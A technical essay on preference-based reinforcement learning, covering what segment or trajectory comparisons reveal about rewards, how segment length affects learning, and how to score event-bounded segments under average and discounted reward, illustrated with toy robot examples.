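The repeating pattern is harmless because the agent cannot change the order of the phases. In the two-room robot, the additions to the discounted return from A are

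5 − 5γ + 5γ² − 5γ³ + … = 5/(1 + γ),

whatever the robot does. From B they come to −5/(1 + γ). Each amount depends on the starting room and not on the policy, so the best action in each room stays the best. The average reward doesn't change at all, because the robot spends half its time in each room. The same reasoning covers the heating controller, which can't make it 3 p.m. more often.

Both remaining ambiguities in the reward are harmless for every planning discount γ, and for average reward, even if the agent's discount differs from the labeller's. The designer must still use the correct value of the labeller's d. This would not hold if the agent could end the task. Knox and colleagues note that adding a constant to the reward is also safe in tasks of fixed duration.

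A change in the environment can also cause harm. If an engineer later gives the two-room robot a way to stay where it is, a reward function that adds 5 units to everything in A would probably make the robot stay in A. More generally, the comparisons provide no information about transitions that never occur in the original environment.

Comparisons have one advantage over many other kinds of data when the environment changes. Skalse and colleagues consider an action with several possible results. An observer who sees only the agent's policy can at best learn the action's expected reward, because adding reward to one result and subtracting it from another can leave the policy unchanged. If the probabilities of the results later change, the expected reward could be almost anything. Segment comparisons avoid this problem because the labeller sees which result occurred and judges it separately.

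### Segments of any length, and whole trajectories

The strongest result in Skalse and colleagues' paper is that logistic comparisons between segments of any length, including zero, determine the reward of every possible transition exactly. A segment of length zero is a single state, with a return of 0. If the labeller prefers one wait at the dock to a segment of length zero with probability 0.731, the log-odds are 1, so the reward for waiting is 1.

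The designer can also find the constant by asking a person to compare segments of different lengths, which seems more practical than asking whether one wait is better than nothing. Adding c to every reward raises a three-step total by 3c and a five-step total by 5c, so comparing them reveals c. But mixing lengths does not always remove the ambiguity caused by a repeating pattern. In the two-room robot, segments of two and four steps both have half their steps in A and half in B, so the labeller's answers still fit both r and r′.

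Comparisons of whole endless trajectories reveal less about the reward than comparisons of short segments. Skalse and colleagues prove that when trajectories begin in the task's starting states, logistic comparisons of their discounted returns identify the reward only up to potential shaping with the same Φ at every starting state. Shaping adds −Φ(s₀) to the return of a whole trajectory, and this term cancels in a comparison if both trajectories start with the same potential. The rewards of transitions that the agent can never reach also stay unknown.

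For the courier, let γ = 0.9 and let the potential be 5 at place 4 and 0 in every other state. Shaping changes the rewards for the steps of the round from 0, 0, 0, 0, 10 to 0, 0, 0, 4.5, 5. One round from the dock has a discounted value of 6.56 either way, so comparing whole trajectories from the dock cannot distinguish the two reward functions. Comparing single steps can, because the final step is now worth 5 instead of 10. In general, shaping changes the discounted return of an n-step segment by γⁿΦ(last state) − Φ(first state), which varies from one segment to another.

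Demonstrations also leave part of the reward undetermined. Cao and colleagues consider an agent that chooses better actions more often but tries all of them. They show that for any policy and any choice of state values, exactly one reward function produces both. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes this result as identifying the reward up to a potential for each state. The courier's world has six possible transitions, each with an unknown reward. Watching the courier reveals one number, how often it waits, and leaves five unknowns. Equal-length comparisons leave only one, the constant. Cao and colleagues can usually reduce the ambiguity to a constant too, but they need demonstrations from two agents that share a reward function and either have different discounts or act in sufficiently different environments.

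### Trajectories scored by average reward

The theorems above use discounted returns. Suppose instead that the labeller scores each endless trajectory by its average reward, and that the agent can reach any state from any other. Two reward functions fit the labeller's comparisons equally well if their difference D has the same average, k, along every trajectory.

An agent can repeat any loop for ever, so the average of D around every loop must be k. Let E = D − k, so that E sums to zero around every loop. Now choose a reference state and define Φ(s) as the sum of E along a path from the reference state to s. It doesn't matter which path one uses. Any two paths to s can return to the reference state by the same route, and each then forms a loop that sums to zero, so the two outward sums must be equal. Extending a path from s to the next state s′ adds E to the sum, which means that E = Φ(s′)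 − Φ(s). Hence

D(s, a, s′) = k + Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

Conversely, a D of this form does not affect comparisons of long-run averages. Its total over T steps is kT + Φ(last state) − Φ(first state), so its average per step approaches k as T grows.

The labeller's answers therefore can't show when in the courier's round the payment comes. Rewards of 10, 0, 0, 0, 0 fit the answers as well as 0, 0, 0, 0, 10. Changing the second sequence into the first adds 10 to the first step and −10 to the last, and these additions cancel over the round but not at each step. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects a related misunderstanding about discounted tasks, that a cycle generates no shaping reward. It points out that individual steps around the cycle can carry positive shaping rewards.

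When the payment comes within a round matters to an agent that discounts, but not to one that maximises average reward. With γ = 0.5, making rounds forever from the dock is worth 0.65 if the payment comes last and 10.32 if it comes first, while waiting is worth 2. A reward learned from discounted comparisons can also mislead an agent that maximises average reward. If the labeller compares discounted returns with γ = 0.9, a potential of 60 at place 4 changes the round's rewards to 0, 0, 0, 54, −50 without affecting any comparison from the dock. The undiscounted total falls from 10 to 4, so an agent that maximises average reward would wait.

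Jiang and colleagues use a related form of shaping on purpose, to guide a learner that maximises average reward. Their potentials can depend on the action as well as the state, so the best policy under the shaped rewards may differ from the original best policy. They recover the original by adding the potential back to each action's learned value before choosing an action.

### Labellers who never make mistakes

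The results so far rely on the labeller sometimes choosing the worse segment. If the labeller always picks the one with the higher score, the answers give only the order of the scores.

Suppose the courier's payment is 4 instead of 10. A round then earns 0.8 per step, less than the 1 per step for waiting, so the best policy changes from making rounds to waiting. The order of single steps stays the same, because they are now worth 0, 1 or 4 instead of 0, 1 or 10. Two-step and three-step segments also keep their order. Four waits now tie with the last four steps of a round, whereas before they earned 4 and those steps earned 10. With five-step segments the order reverses, since five waits earn 5 and a complete round now earns 4 instead of 10.

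The tie at four steps occurs only because the payment is exactly 4. If the payment were 4.5, waiting would still be the best policy, but no segment shorter than five steps would show it. Segments of any length can fail in this way. Suppose a round takes m steps and ends with a single payment, and segments have n steps, where n < m. All payments above n produce the same ranking of segments, because any segment with the payment then beats any segment without it. But the best policy under average reward depends on whether the payment is above m. A designer with error-free labels therefore needs segments at least as long as the round.

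Under the logistic model, even comparisons of single steps are enough to distinguish a reward of 10 from a reward of 4. The labeller mistakenly prefers a reward of 1 to a reward of 10 about once in 8,100 labels, and to a reward of 4 about once in 21. If the true reward is 10, the designer can rule out 4 fairly quickly, because if it were 4, there would be less than a 1% chance of getting 100 labels without such a mistake. Telling 10 from 9 is much harder. With a reward of 9, the labeller makes the mistake about once in 3,000 labels, so 1,000 labels would probably contain no mistakes in either case.

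Random errors make this harder still. Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers are random. At that rate, the labeller would prefer the wait about once in 20 labels if the payment is 10 and once in 11 if it is 4, which is still a detectable difference. For payments of 10 and 9, the rates would be 5.01% and 5.03%. When the gap in reward is large, realistic amounts of data therefore show little more than which option has the higher reward.

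This also explains why a labeller who makes mistakes can be more informative than one who doesn't. Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends on the exact form of the mistakes. Under the logistic model, mistakes become rarer as the gap in reward between the two stretches grows, so their frequency can be used to estimate the gap. A labeller who made mistakes 5% of the time whatever the gap would reveal only the order, and a designer who fitted the logistic model to those answers would infer gaps that did not exist.

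### Two counterexamples with error-free labels

Knox and colleagues call a preference model identifiable if every reward function that fits unlimited preference labels has the same best policies as the true one. They require this for every task and segment length. They show that partial return is not identifiable when labels are error-free, using one example with fixed-length segments and another with random outcomes.

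In the first example, an agent can end the task immediately by taking a direct exit, or it can move to a neighbouring state and end the task from there. Suppose the direct exit gives a reward of −4 and every other step gives −1. The longer route totals −2, so it is better. If the other steps give −3 instead, the longer route totals −6 and the agent should take the direct exit. The direct exit is the worst single step in both cases, so comparing single steps can't show which route is better. Adding another state to the longer route makes comparisons of two-step segments fail in the same way, and so on for any fixed length.

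The example depends on a terminal state, since the exit, despite its penalty, is attractive only because it prevents further losses. The courier example shows that error-free labels can fail in the same way when the task never ends.

In Knox and colleagues' other example, the agent chooses between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning some amount and losing 10. If a win is worth 11, the gamble is better on average, and if it is worth 9, the safe action is better. In both cases, an error-free labeller prefers a win to the safe result and the safe result to a loss, so these preferences don't show which action is better. Longer segments don't help because the agent makes this choice only once.

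Equal-length comparisons can show whether a gamble is worthwhile if the agent returns to the same choice after every step. If a loss is worth −10, a two-step segment with one win and one loss totals 1 when a win is worth 11 and −1 when it is worth 9. Comparing this segment with two safe steps, which total 0, distinguishes the two cases. A continuing task can therefore provide information that a single choice can't, if the segments are long enough to include both outcomes.

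Another remedy is to ask the labeller to choose between lotteries over whole trajectories. Skalse and colleagues show that these preferences determine the reward up to a positive scale factor and the same potential shaping as before, even if the labeller makes no mistakes. The labeller has to weigh outcomes by their probability, so the preferences reveal how far apart the outcomes are in value, relative to one another.

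They also bound how much about the reward remains unknown when the order of segments of every length is known without error. The scale of the rewards always remains unknown. At most, the rewards can also change in ways that preserve the ranking of single-step rewards and keep zero rewards at zero. Both extremes occur. In a world with one state and two actions, worth 1 and 1 + γ, one step of the second action ties with two steps of the first, which fixes the ratio between their rewards. In a world where the agent receives one positive reward and then nothing forever, any positive value for that reward is consistent with the order.

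### What each kind of data leaves open

The table assumes a continuing task in which the agent can reach any state from any other. "Discounted" means the agent plans with some γ below 1. When the labeller or demonstrator also discounts an endless future, the agent uses the same γ.

| Data | What remains unknown about the reward | Does it matter under discounted return? | Does it matter under average reward? |
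|---|---|---|---|
| n-step segments, logistic choice, d below 1 | A constant | No | No |
| n-step segments, logistic choice, d = 1, n and the period share no factor | A constant | No | No |
| n-step segments, logistic choice, d = 1, n and the period share a factor | A constant and a repeating pattern | No | No |
| Segments of any length, including zero, logistic choice | Nothing, for transitions that can occur | No | No |
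| Whole trajectories scored by discounted return, logistic choice | Potential shaping with equal Φ at all starting states | No | It can |
| Lotteries over whole trajectories scored by discounted return | The same shaping and a positive scale factor | No | It can |
| Whole trajectories scored by average reward, logistic choice | A constant plus Φ(s′) − Φ(s) | It can | No |
| Demonstrations by an agent that chooses better actions more often | Potential shaping, and how reward divides among the possible results of an action | No | It can |
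| n-step segments, error-free choice | Any change that preserves the order of n-step scores | It can | It can |
| Segments of any length, error-free choice | At least a positive scale factor, and in some tasks much more | It can, if outcomes are random | It can, if outcomes are random |

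## Choosing how long segments run

Short segments can be enough when a designer uses labels to learn the reward for each step. An algorithm fits a reward function to many labels, and a planner works out the long-run consequences. But short segments can lead to the wrong conclusion when the designer uses labels to compare policies directly, judging one policy better because its clips usually beat the other's.

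### Short clips of the courier

Suppose software cuts clips from two recordings, one of a courier robot that always waits and one of a courier robot that always makes the round. The labeller always prefers the clip with the higher total reward. A clip of the round is equally likely to start at the dock or at any of the four places. A three-step clip of the round includes the payment of 10 if it starts at place 2, 3 or 4, and earns nothing otherwise. Three steps of waiting earn 3, so the labeller prefers waiting in 40% of comparisons.

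| Steps in clip | Total for waiting | Possible totals for the round | Comparisons that waiting wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 or 10 | 80% |
| 2 | 2 | 0 or 10 | 60% |
| 3 | 3 | 0 or 10 | 40% |
| 4 | 4 | 0 or 10 | 20% |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 0% |

The round also wins every comparison of clips longer than five steps. Collecting more labels does not correct for clips that are too short. With two-step clips, waiting wins 60% of the time however many pairs the labeller sees. If the round took 50 steps and gave a reward of 100, only 3 of the 50 possible starting points would give a three-step clip that includes the reward, and waiting would win 94% of the time.

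The same short clips can lead to the right decision if the designer fits a reward function to them. Under the logistic model, comparisons of any one fixed length determine the reward up to ambiguities that don't affect which policy is best. Even one-step clips show that the last step of the round is worth 9 more than a wait, and a wait 1 more than any other step. The planner can then add up the rewards for five steps of the round and five steps of waiting, and choose the round. This relies on the labeller making mistakes at the rate the model predicts, since error-free labels are enough only when clips are as long as the round.

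### Clips that stand in for the whole future

If a clip has to represent everything a policy will ever do, the designer needs to know how much the clip leaves out. With a discount factor γ and rewards between 0 and R, the discounted return is at most R/(1 − γ). The rewards after the first n steps add at most γⁿR/(1 − γ), which is a share γⁿ of that maximum. This share falls below 1% after 44 steps when γ = 0.9, 459 when γ = 0.99 and 4,603 when γ = 0.999.

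*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) uses this fact to justify a theory in which the labeller compares trajectories of infinite length. The paper notes that in practice one can cut each trajectory at a length that grows with the logarithm of the accuracy required. The allowed error can be set as a share of the maximum discounted total or as an amount of reward. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, an error of 1% of the maximum is 1 unit of reward, and limiting the error to 0.01 units takes 917 steps.

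These lengths are safe for any task, so they are often much longer than a particular task needs. For the courier with γ = 0.99, starting from the dock, the round is worth 96 more than waiting, and the largest conceivable return is 1,000. The missing rewards therefore can't reverse the ranking once γⁿ is below 0.096, which takes 234 steps. But clips that start at the dock rank the two policies correctly from five steps onward.

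For average reward, the error comes from the two ends of the clip. The differential value h satisfies

h(s) = expected value of [r − g + h(s′)].

Adding this up over n steps cancels the values of all the states in between, which leaves

expected mean reward of the clip = g + [h(first state) − expected h(last state)]/n.

The expected mean therefore differs from g by at most the spread of h (its highest value minus its lowest) divided by n. In the courier's round, place 4 is worth 8 more than the dock, so the mean of an n-step clip is within 8/n of 2. Any clip longer than eight steps averages more than 1, so it beats waiting.

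A clip is long enough if n is greater than the sum of the two policies' spreads divided by the gap between their averages, so a smaller gap calls for longer clips. If the payment were 6, the round would average 1.2 per step and h would have a spread of 4.8, so the bound would guarantee the right verdict only for clips longer than 24 steps. Five-step clips would still always give the right verdict, because each contains exactly one payment, but with seven-step clips waiting would win 60% of the comparisons. Lengthening a clip can therefore make the verdict worse. A designer rarely knows the spreads and the gap in advance. They depend on how slowly the task unfolds. For example, a 50-step round that pays 100 has a spread of 98.

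Random rewards add sampling noise. Suppose the round gives a reward of 20 or 0 with equal probability, still averaging 2 per step. Waiting then scores higher in half of comparisons between five-step clips, about 19% between 25-step clips and about 5% between 50-step clips. As the clip length n grows, the typical error from noise shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, more slowly than the error from the ends of the clip.

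### How much one answer reveals

Long clips can make each answer less informative, even if the labeller has perfect memory. If the labeller prefers the better clip with probability p, a small change in the difference between the clips' scores changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. One answer also gives p(1 − p) of statistical information about that difference. This information is highest, at 0.25, when the labeller is equally likely to choose either clip. At p = 0.99 it is about 0.01, so the designer needs about 25 times as many answers to estimate the difference equally well.

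A longer clip also magnifies any steady advantage. If one behaviour earns δ more per step than another, n-step clips differ by nδ, and an answer carries n²p(1 − p) units of information about δ. The table shows the result for δ = 0.1, and its last column divides the information by 2n, the number of steps the labeller has to watch.

| Steps in clip | Probability of choosing the better clip | Information per answer | Information per step watched |
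|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.525 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.622 | 5.9 | 0.59 |
| 15 | 0.818 | 33.6 | 1.12 |
| 24 | 0.917 | 43.9 | 0.92 |
| 50 | 0.993 | 16.6 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.99995 | 0.45 | 0.002 |

The best length is about 24 steps if the limit is the number of answers and about 15 if the limit is viewing time. A labeller watching 100-step clips almost always chooses correctly, which is ideal for deciding which behaviour is better, but the answers give little information about how large the advantage is. Occasional random answers make long clips even less informative. If 10% of answers are random, the information from a 50-step clip falls from 16.6 to about 1.7. The best length is inversely proportional to δ, so it grows if the behaviours in a pair become more alike as the agent improves.

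The calculation assumes that one unit of reward affects the labeller equally in a short clip and a long one. If one behaviour has a steady advantage, a labeller who judged the average quality of each clip would prefer it with the same probability at every length, so a longer clip would be no more informative. The experiments described below don't settle which assumption is closer to human judgement, because those that vary the length use simulated answers.

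A similar drawback appears in the theory of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues. Their bound on the number of comparisons is proportional to κ, the largest possible value of 1/[p(1 − p)]. If rewards lie between −0.1 and 0.1, two endless trajectories can differ by up to 2 when γ = 0.9 and by up to 20 when γ = 0.99. This raises κ from about 10 to about 485 million. The bound is pessimistic because it allows for the most lopsided pair possible. Their main experiment used a simulated cart that had to balance a pole, a task usually run in episodes. Their algorithms performed about as well as one given the true reward.

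### Attention and credit

People also find long clips hard to judge, and Assmus gives the example of comparing hours of driving. A labeller who has forgotten the beginning of a clip by the end is in effect judging a shorter clip, so the extra length is wasted. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* that shorter segments let annotators concentrate on one manoeuvre at a time, such as crossing an intersection or parking. But a very short clip, such as a single movement of a robot arm, may show too little context for a person to tell whether the movement was good.

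Longer clips also make it harder to work out which steps deserve credit. An answer about a 50-step clip depends on the sum of 50 rewards, and many different sets of rewards have the same sum. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) study the extreme case, where the agent sees only the total reward of each episode. They construct two-step tasks where the number of episodes needed to find a good policy grows exponentially with d, the number of parameters in the reward function. If the agent sees the reward for each step, a number proportional to d² is enough, apart from logarithmic factors.

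Some tasks are easier. Chen and colleagues also give an algorithm that needs data growing only as the cube of the episode length, provided that a limited range of experience covers the situations that different policies lead to. They extend it to comparisons of whole trajectories with equivalent efficiency. Credit assignment can therefore be a severe or a moderate obstacle, depending on the task and the form of the reward function.

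### Rating each segment separately

Du and colleagues isolate the effect of length by dividing an episode of H steps into m equal segments and collecting feedback on each one. In one setting, the agent receives the segment's total reward plus noise. In the other, it receives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the probability of a thumbs-up is the logistic function of the segment's total reward. They measure lost reward, which is how much less total reward the agent earns while learning than the best policy would have earned.

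With thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback, their bound on lost reward contains the factor exp(H·r_max/2m), where r_max is the largest reward for one step. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid a factor almost this large. The factor arises because p(1 − p) shrinks. When a segment's total reward is large, nearly every segment of reasonable behaviour gets a thumbs-up, so the feedback barely distinguishes good actions from slightly worse ones.

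The experiment used a nine-state task with 100-step episodes and rewards between −0.5 and 0.5, and each of its 20 runs had 30,000 episodes. The factor in the bound is about 3.5 for 20 segments of five steps, 148 for five segments of 20 steps and 72 billion for a single segment of 100 steps. The measured loss also rose very sharply as the number of segments fell from 20 to 1.

When the feedback was the total reward, the number of segments hardly mattered. More segments give the agent more observations, but each covers fewer steps, and the two effects cancel when the goal is to estimate the total for an episode. So in these tasks, long segments did harm mostly because the total was reduced to a yes-or-no answer. Spreading credit over many steps did little harm by itself, although the construction by Chen and colleagues shows that it can be harmful when the reward function has a less convenient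 form.

*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) finds the same contrast in tasks where a list of features describes each state and action, so that the agent can generalise between them. The experiment used episodes of 24 steps with rewards of at most 0.1, tried between 1 and 24 segments, and ran each algorithm 20 times. Shorter segments substantially reduced the loss from yes-or-no feedback but made only a small difference to the loss from totals. The exponential factor here ranges only from about 1.05 to 3.3, so long segments do much less harm when the rewards are small compared with the noise in the labeller's answers.

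They also tried segments of unequal length, dividing each episode into four or six parts. Equal parts gave the smallest loss, and the loss generally rose as the parts became more uneven. In the theory, a segment of length ℓ adds a penalty of roughly exp(ℓ·r_max), so lengthening one segment can raise the total penalty by more than shortening others lowers it. With r_max = 0.5, dividing 20 steps into 10 and 10 gives a total of about 297, while dividing them into 15 and 5 gives about 1,820. It is an open problem whether a cleverer algorithm could benefit from placing the cuts according to what happens in the episode.

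These results apply only partly to comparisons, because a comparison depends on the difference between two segments' totals, rather than on one segment's total as a rating does. If two long clips total 50 and 49, both will almost certainly get a thumbs-up, but a labeller comparing them will prefer the better one only about 73% of the time. Long clips can still be informative if the designer pairs clips of similar quality. All the tasks in both papers were episodic, so a single segment could cover everything the agent did, which is impossible in a continuing task.

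A smaller experiment used comparisons and found a milder effect in the opposite direction. *LEMUR* (2026) describes a method for learning from several teachers who weight several goals differently. With 300 queries per teacher, the method still worked when segments shrank from 50 steps to 35 and even to 1, though longer segments gave somewhat better results. Segment length made more difference than choosing the queries about which the reward model was most uncertain. However, for the same number of queries, a teacher sees 50 times as many steps with 50-step segments as with single steps, so this test favours long segments if viewing time is the main constraint.

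### Balancing length against the number of segments

Assmus's method, SP3O, uses labels as verdicts and never fits a reward function. It repeats these steps:

1. Run a reference policy and cut the recorded trajectories into segments of L steps that don't overlap.
2. Draw pairs of segments and collect several answers for each pair.
3. Use the logistic model to convert the share of answers in favour of each segment into an estimated difference in score.
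4. Estimate how much better a new policy would be by giving more weight to segments whose actions it is more likely to take, and adjust the policy in the direction of improvement.

Judging segments only by the rewards inside them would fail in the same way as comparing the courier's three-step clips. SP3O therefore assumes that the labeller also estimates the reward the policy would collect after the segment ends. If these estimates are correct and the current policy produced the segments, the direction of improvement is on average the same as for whole trajectories.

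The choice of L then depends on how good the labeller's estimates are. Suppose the labeller watches N steps in total, the estimate of the future is wrong by at most ν, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. With probability 1 − ε, the error in a policy's estimated value is at most

[1/(1 − γ)] × √(L log(2/ε)/N) + γᴸ⁻¹ν.

The first term grows with L because there are fewer segments when each is longer. The second shrinks because the labeller is guessing about rewards that are further away and so count for less. With γ = 0.99, ν = 10 and ε = 0.05, the bound is lowest at about 135 steps when N = 100,000 and at about 290 when N = 1,000,000, so a larger budget favours longer segments. The formula assumes that the designer can recover the scores accurately from the answers, so it leaves out the loss of information when choices are nearly certain.

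Assmus tested this trade-off on a simulated running robot, using segments of 5 to 40 steps and six labelling budgets, the largest 32 times the smallest. Across 4,000 runs per setting, the best length rose steadily with the budget, as the formula predicts.

Another experiment compared SP3O with three methods that judge whole trajectories. It used three simulated robots and averaged 100 runs for each setting. As the trajectories grew to 1,000 steps, SP3O's reward per step held steady or improved, while the other methods' often fell. On each robot, SP3O beat every other method at 1,000 steps with at least one of the segment lengths tried (5, 20 and 50).

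Some features of the design helped the short segments. Assmus equalised the number of steps shown to the simulated labeller, but not the number of answers. With 1,000-step trajectories, two of the competing methods used 45 pairs per update, while 20-step segments gave 2,250 pairs for the same viewing time. The simulated labeller answered 50 times for each pair. It also had access to the rewards in the rest of each recording, which a person would have to guess. However, Assmus scaled the labeller's sensitivity so that longer trajectories did not automatically produce near-certain answers, which removed one usual disadvantage of length.

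Although the theory of SP3O covers tasks that never end, all the robot experiments used episodes of fixed length. Assmus also trained a language model to write less toxic text, another episodic task since every passage ended. Each sentence was a segment, and the limit on passage length ranged from 64 to 256 tokens (words or parts of words). With longer passages, SP3O reduced toxicity faster, while the two methods that compared whole passages reduced it more slowly.

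### Using a segment's score to judge single steps

The most common approach learns a score for each step from comparisons of segments, then trains the agent on the individual scores. Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) argue in *PAWS* that these scores are unreliable because the comparisons constrain only their sum over each segment. Scores of 3 and 1 for two steps have the same total as scores of 1 and 3, but they teach the agent to repeat different actions.

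This problem comes from limited data. Under the logistic model, unlimited comparisons of overlapping clips would eventually separate the contributions of individual steps. In practice, a designer may have a few hundred answers about long clips and a neural network that can divide the credit among their steps in many ways. Taranovic and colleagues, for example, used 50 or 500 comparisons of 64-step segments.

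Their method learns a score for each action and sums the scores over each segment. It then trains the agent to imitate the recorded actions, giving every action in a segment the same weight, which grows exponentially with the segment's total. The scores are meant to measure how good each action was compared with the alternatives, an idea they take from Knox and colleagues, so an action can get credit even if its reward falls outside the segment. To test their argument, they compared this method with a version that weights each action by its own score.

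| Average success on ten robot-arm tasks | Weights from whole segments | Weights from single steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50 comparisons, simple network | 51% | 40% |
| 50 comparisons, transformer | 52% | 44% |
| 500 comparisons, simple network | 78% | 67% |
| 500 comparisons, transformer | 78% | 63% |

In another test, they trained the transformer once, on 500 comparisons of 64-step segments, and shortened only the segments used to update the policy. Success fell from 78.2% with 64 steps to 75.8% with 32, 69.9% with 16 and 64.3% with 8. Since the transformer was the same each time, the drop must come from using it to score shorter segments than it was trained on.

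They also checked whether the trained policies agreed with an expert policy about which actions within a segment were most likely. The average rank correlation was 0.22 with segment weights and 0.05 with single-step weights, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Weighting whole segments therefore reduces the problem of assigning credit but is far from solving it.

A further experiment also varied the length of the compared segments. The number of segments stayed at 1,000, but the number of comparisons rose as the segments got shorter, from 10,000 for 64 steps to 20,000 for 32 steps and so on. Single-step weights worked well when the labeller judged single steps, but performance dropped sharply as the segments grew to about 16 steps and stayed low beyond that. Segment weights were much less sensitive to length. One-step comparisons did well here partly because the labels came from an expert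 policy that could reliably judge a single action, which few people could do from one frame of video.

Taranovic and colleagues collected human answers for two of the tasks, from ten people who each compared 50 pairs per task. Segment weights gave the highest success rate on both tasks, with 57% at pressing a button, against 55% for the best competing method, and 86% at opening a door, against 77%. The difference on the button task is well within the margin of error, and the experiment did not vary segment length.

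The advantage of segment weights also depends on where the data come from. The recordings came from four policies, ranging from poor to expert, so a segment that was good overall tended to be good throughout. If a segment mixes good and bad actions, giving them all the same weight teaches the agent to repeat the bad ones. Taranovic and colleagues expect single-step weights to work better for such segments. Long segments from a continuing task may well be mixed, particularly if the agent's policy changes during the recording. The experiments did not test this, since they used fixed sets of recordings from episodic tasks, including walking tasks with episodes of 250 steps.

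## Cutting by the clock or by events

A fixed window may show a labeller half of one delivery and the beginning of the next. The designer can instead cut the stream at events, so that each segment is one delivery, one charging cycle or one conversation. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) introduced a standard way to describe such stretches, as "options". An option has a set of states where it can start, a policy to follow, and a condition that ends it, such as the robot docking with its battery charger. An option can also time out, and segments cut at events need a time limit too, because a stuck robot may never finish its delivery.

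A complete delivery is usually easier to judge than a fragment, because the labeller sees both the effort and the result. Clips of the courier's round that run from dock to dock all start in the same place and include the payment. Their drawback is that, unlike fixed windows, they vary in length. Taranovic and colleagues justify their fixed windows by saying that reliable preferences are hard to get over long trajectories, which is a reason to keep segments short but not to make them equal in length.

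### Three ways to score a delivery

Suppose a robot returns to its depot after every delivery and can take either of two routes. Route X always earns 6 in 3 minutes. Route Y earns 10 in 2 minutes when traffic is light and 2 in 10 minutes when it is heavy. Light and heavy traffic are equally likely.

| Score for one delivery | X | Y, light traffic | Y, heavy traffic | Y on average | Better route |
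|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward | 6 | 10 | 2 | 6 | Tie |
| Reward per minute | 2 | 5 | 0.2 | 2.6 | Y |
| Total reward minus 2 per minute | 0 | 6 | −18 | −6 | X |

In 6,000 minutes the robot can make 2,000 deliveries by route X and earn 12,000. It can make about 1,000 by route Y in the same time. It earns a total of 5,000 from half of these in 1,000 minutes, and a total of 1,000 from the other half in 5,000 minutes. In the long run, the robot therefore earns 2 per minute by route X and 1 per minute by route Y.

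The renewal-reward theorem gives the general rule. Suppose the deliveries are independent and follow the same probabilities. As their number n grows, the total reward divided by n approaches the expected reward E[R], and the total time divided by n approaches the expected duration E[T]. Dividing the first by the second gives

long-run reward per minute = E[R] / E[T].

A delivery's reward and duration may depend on each other, as they do on route Y. *Optimal Nudging* (2015) uses this ratio to define the average reward of a policy whose actions vary in duration.

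Averaging the rates of separate deliveries gives the wrong answer because a 2-minute delivery counts as much as a 10-minute one. On route Y, the robot spends five-sixths of its time in heavy traffic. Weighting the two rates by time gives 1/6 × 5 + 5/6 × 0.2 = 1, the correct figure. Fixed windows apply this weighting automatically, since slow deliveries take up five-sixths of the minutes in a long recording.

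Shtossel, Shaham and colleagues (2026), in *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs*, recommend using the harmonic mean of the rates instead, mainly for tasks where rewards and durations drift over time. This is the number of deliveries divided by the sum of T/R. It gives the correct average speed, about 26.7 km/h, for a car that covers the same distance first at 20 km/h and then at 40. For route Y it gives 2/(0.2 + 5), or about 0.38, when the true rate is 1. The harmonic mean is correct when every delivery earns the same reward, and the ordinary mean is correct when every delivery takes the same time, but route Y meets neither condition. Shtossel and colleagues prove that the harmonic mean equals the ratio of totals only when R and T/R have zero covariance. They attribute any disagreement to an error in the ratio, but the harmonic mean is the incorrect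 one in a task like this, where the probabilities stay the same.

### Subtracting the cost of time

The third score is R − ρT, where ρ is a reference rate. Its average for a route is

E[R] − ρE[T] = E[T] × (the route's own long-run rate − ρ).

If ρ is the best achievable rate, the best route therefore scores 0 on average and every worse route scores below 0.

Other values of ρ can give the wrong order. Suppose route Z earns 9 in 6 minutes, or 1.5 per minute. With ρ = 2, Z scores −3 and route X scores 0, which is the correct order. With ρ = 0.5, Z scores 6 and X scores 4.5, so the worse route ranks first. A reference rate that is too low favours long deliveries with large totals, and one that is too high favours short deliveries. Any value between two routes' rates ranks that pair correctly, because the better route scores above 0 and the worse one below.

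The designer rarely knows the best rate in advance, so learning algorithms estimate it as they go. One of them, SMART, divides the total reward so far by the total time so far. Saha, Deb and colleagues (2026), in *Non-asymptotic Convergence of Average-reward Q-learning with Options*, study algorithms that solve the equation

value of an option = E[R] − ρE[T] + expected value of the best option where it ends.

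Both routes end at the depot, so the last term is the same for each and R − ρT is enough to rank them. Saha and colleagues also analyse a version that subtracts ρ from the reward at every step, which gives the same total over a delivery. They prove that in both versions the expected squared error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/k, where k is the number of rounds of updates. A designer who has learned a reward for each step can therefore plan without using the event boundaries.

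The designer still has to consider the size of the differences. A labeller who always picked the delivery with the higher R − 2T would prefer route Y in light traffic and route X in heavy traffic, so each route would win half the comparisons. Route X is better because it wins by 18 and loses by only 6.

### The discounted version

Under discounting, a long delivery also delays everything that comes after it. Sutton and colleagues define the value of taking an option for T steps and then following a policy as the expected value of

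r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵀ⁻¹rᵀ₋₁ + γᵀV(state where the option ends),

where V is the discounted value of what follows.

Suppose each step lasts one minute and the payment comes on the last step of a trip. With γ = 0.99, the discounted payment from one trip is nearly the same for both routes: 5.88 for route X and an average of 5.86 for route Y. But repeating route X for ever is worth 198.0, and repeating route Y for ever is worth only 101.5. Taking route Y once and then route X for ever is worth 192.4, so a single trip by route Y lowers the value by 5.6.

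This loss is close to the difference of 6 that comes from subtracting 2 per minute. Delaying a future worth V by T steps reduces its value by (1 − γᵀ)V. When γ is near 1, 1 − γᵀ is close to T(1 − γ), and (1 − γ)V is close to the long-run rate, so the loss is close to the rate times T. At low γ, the order can reverse. Below about 0.73, route Y is better, because half the time it yields 10 one minute sooner than route X yields 6.

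### What unequal lengths reveal

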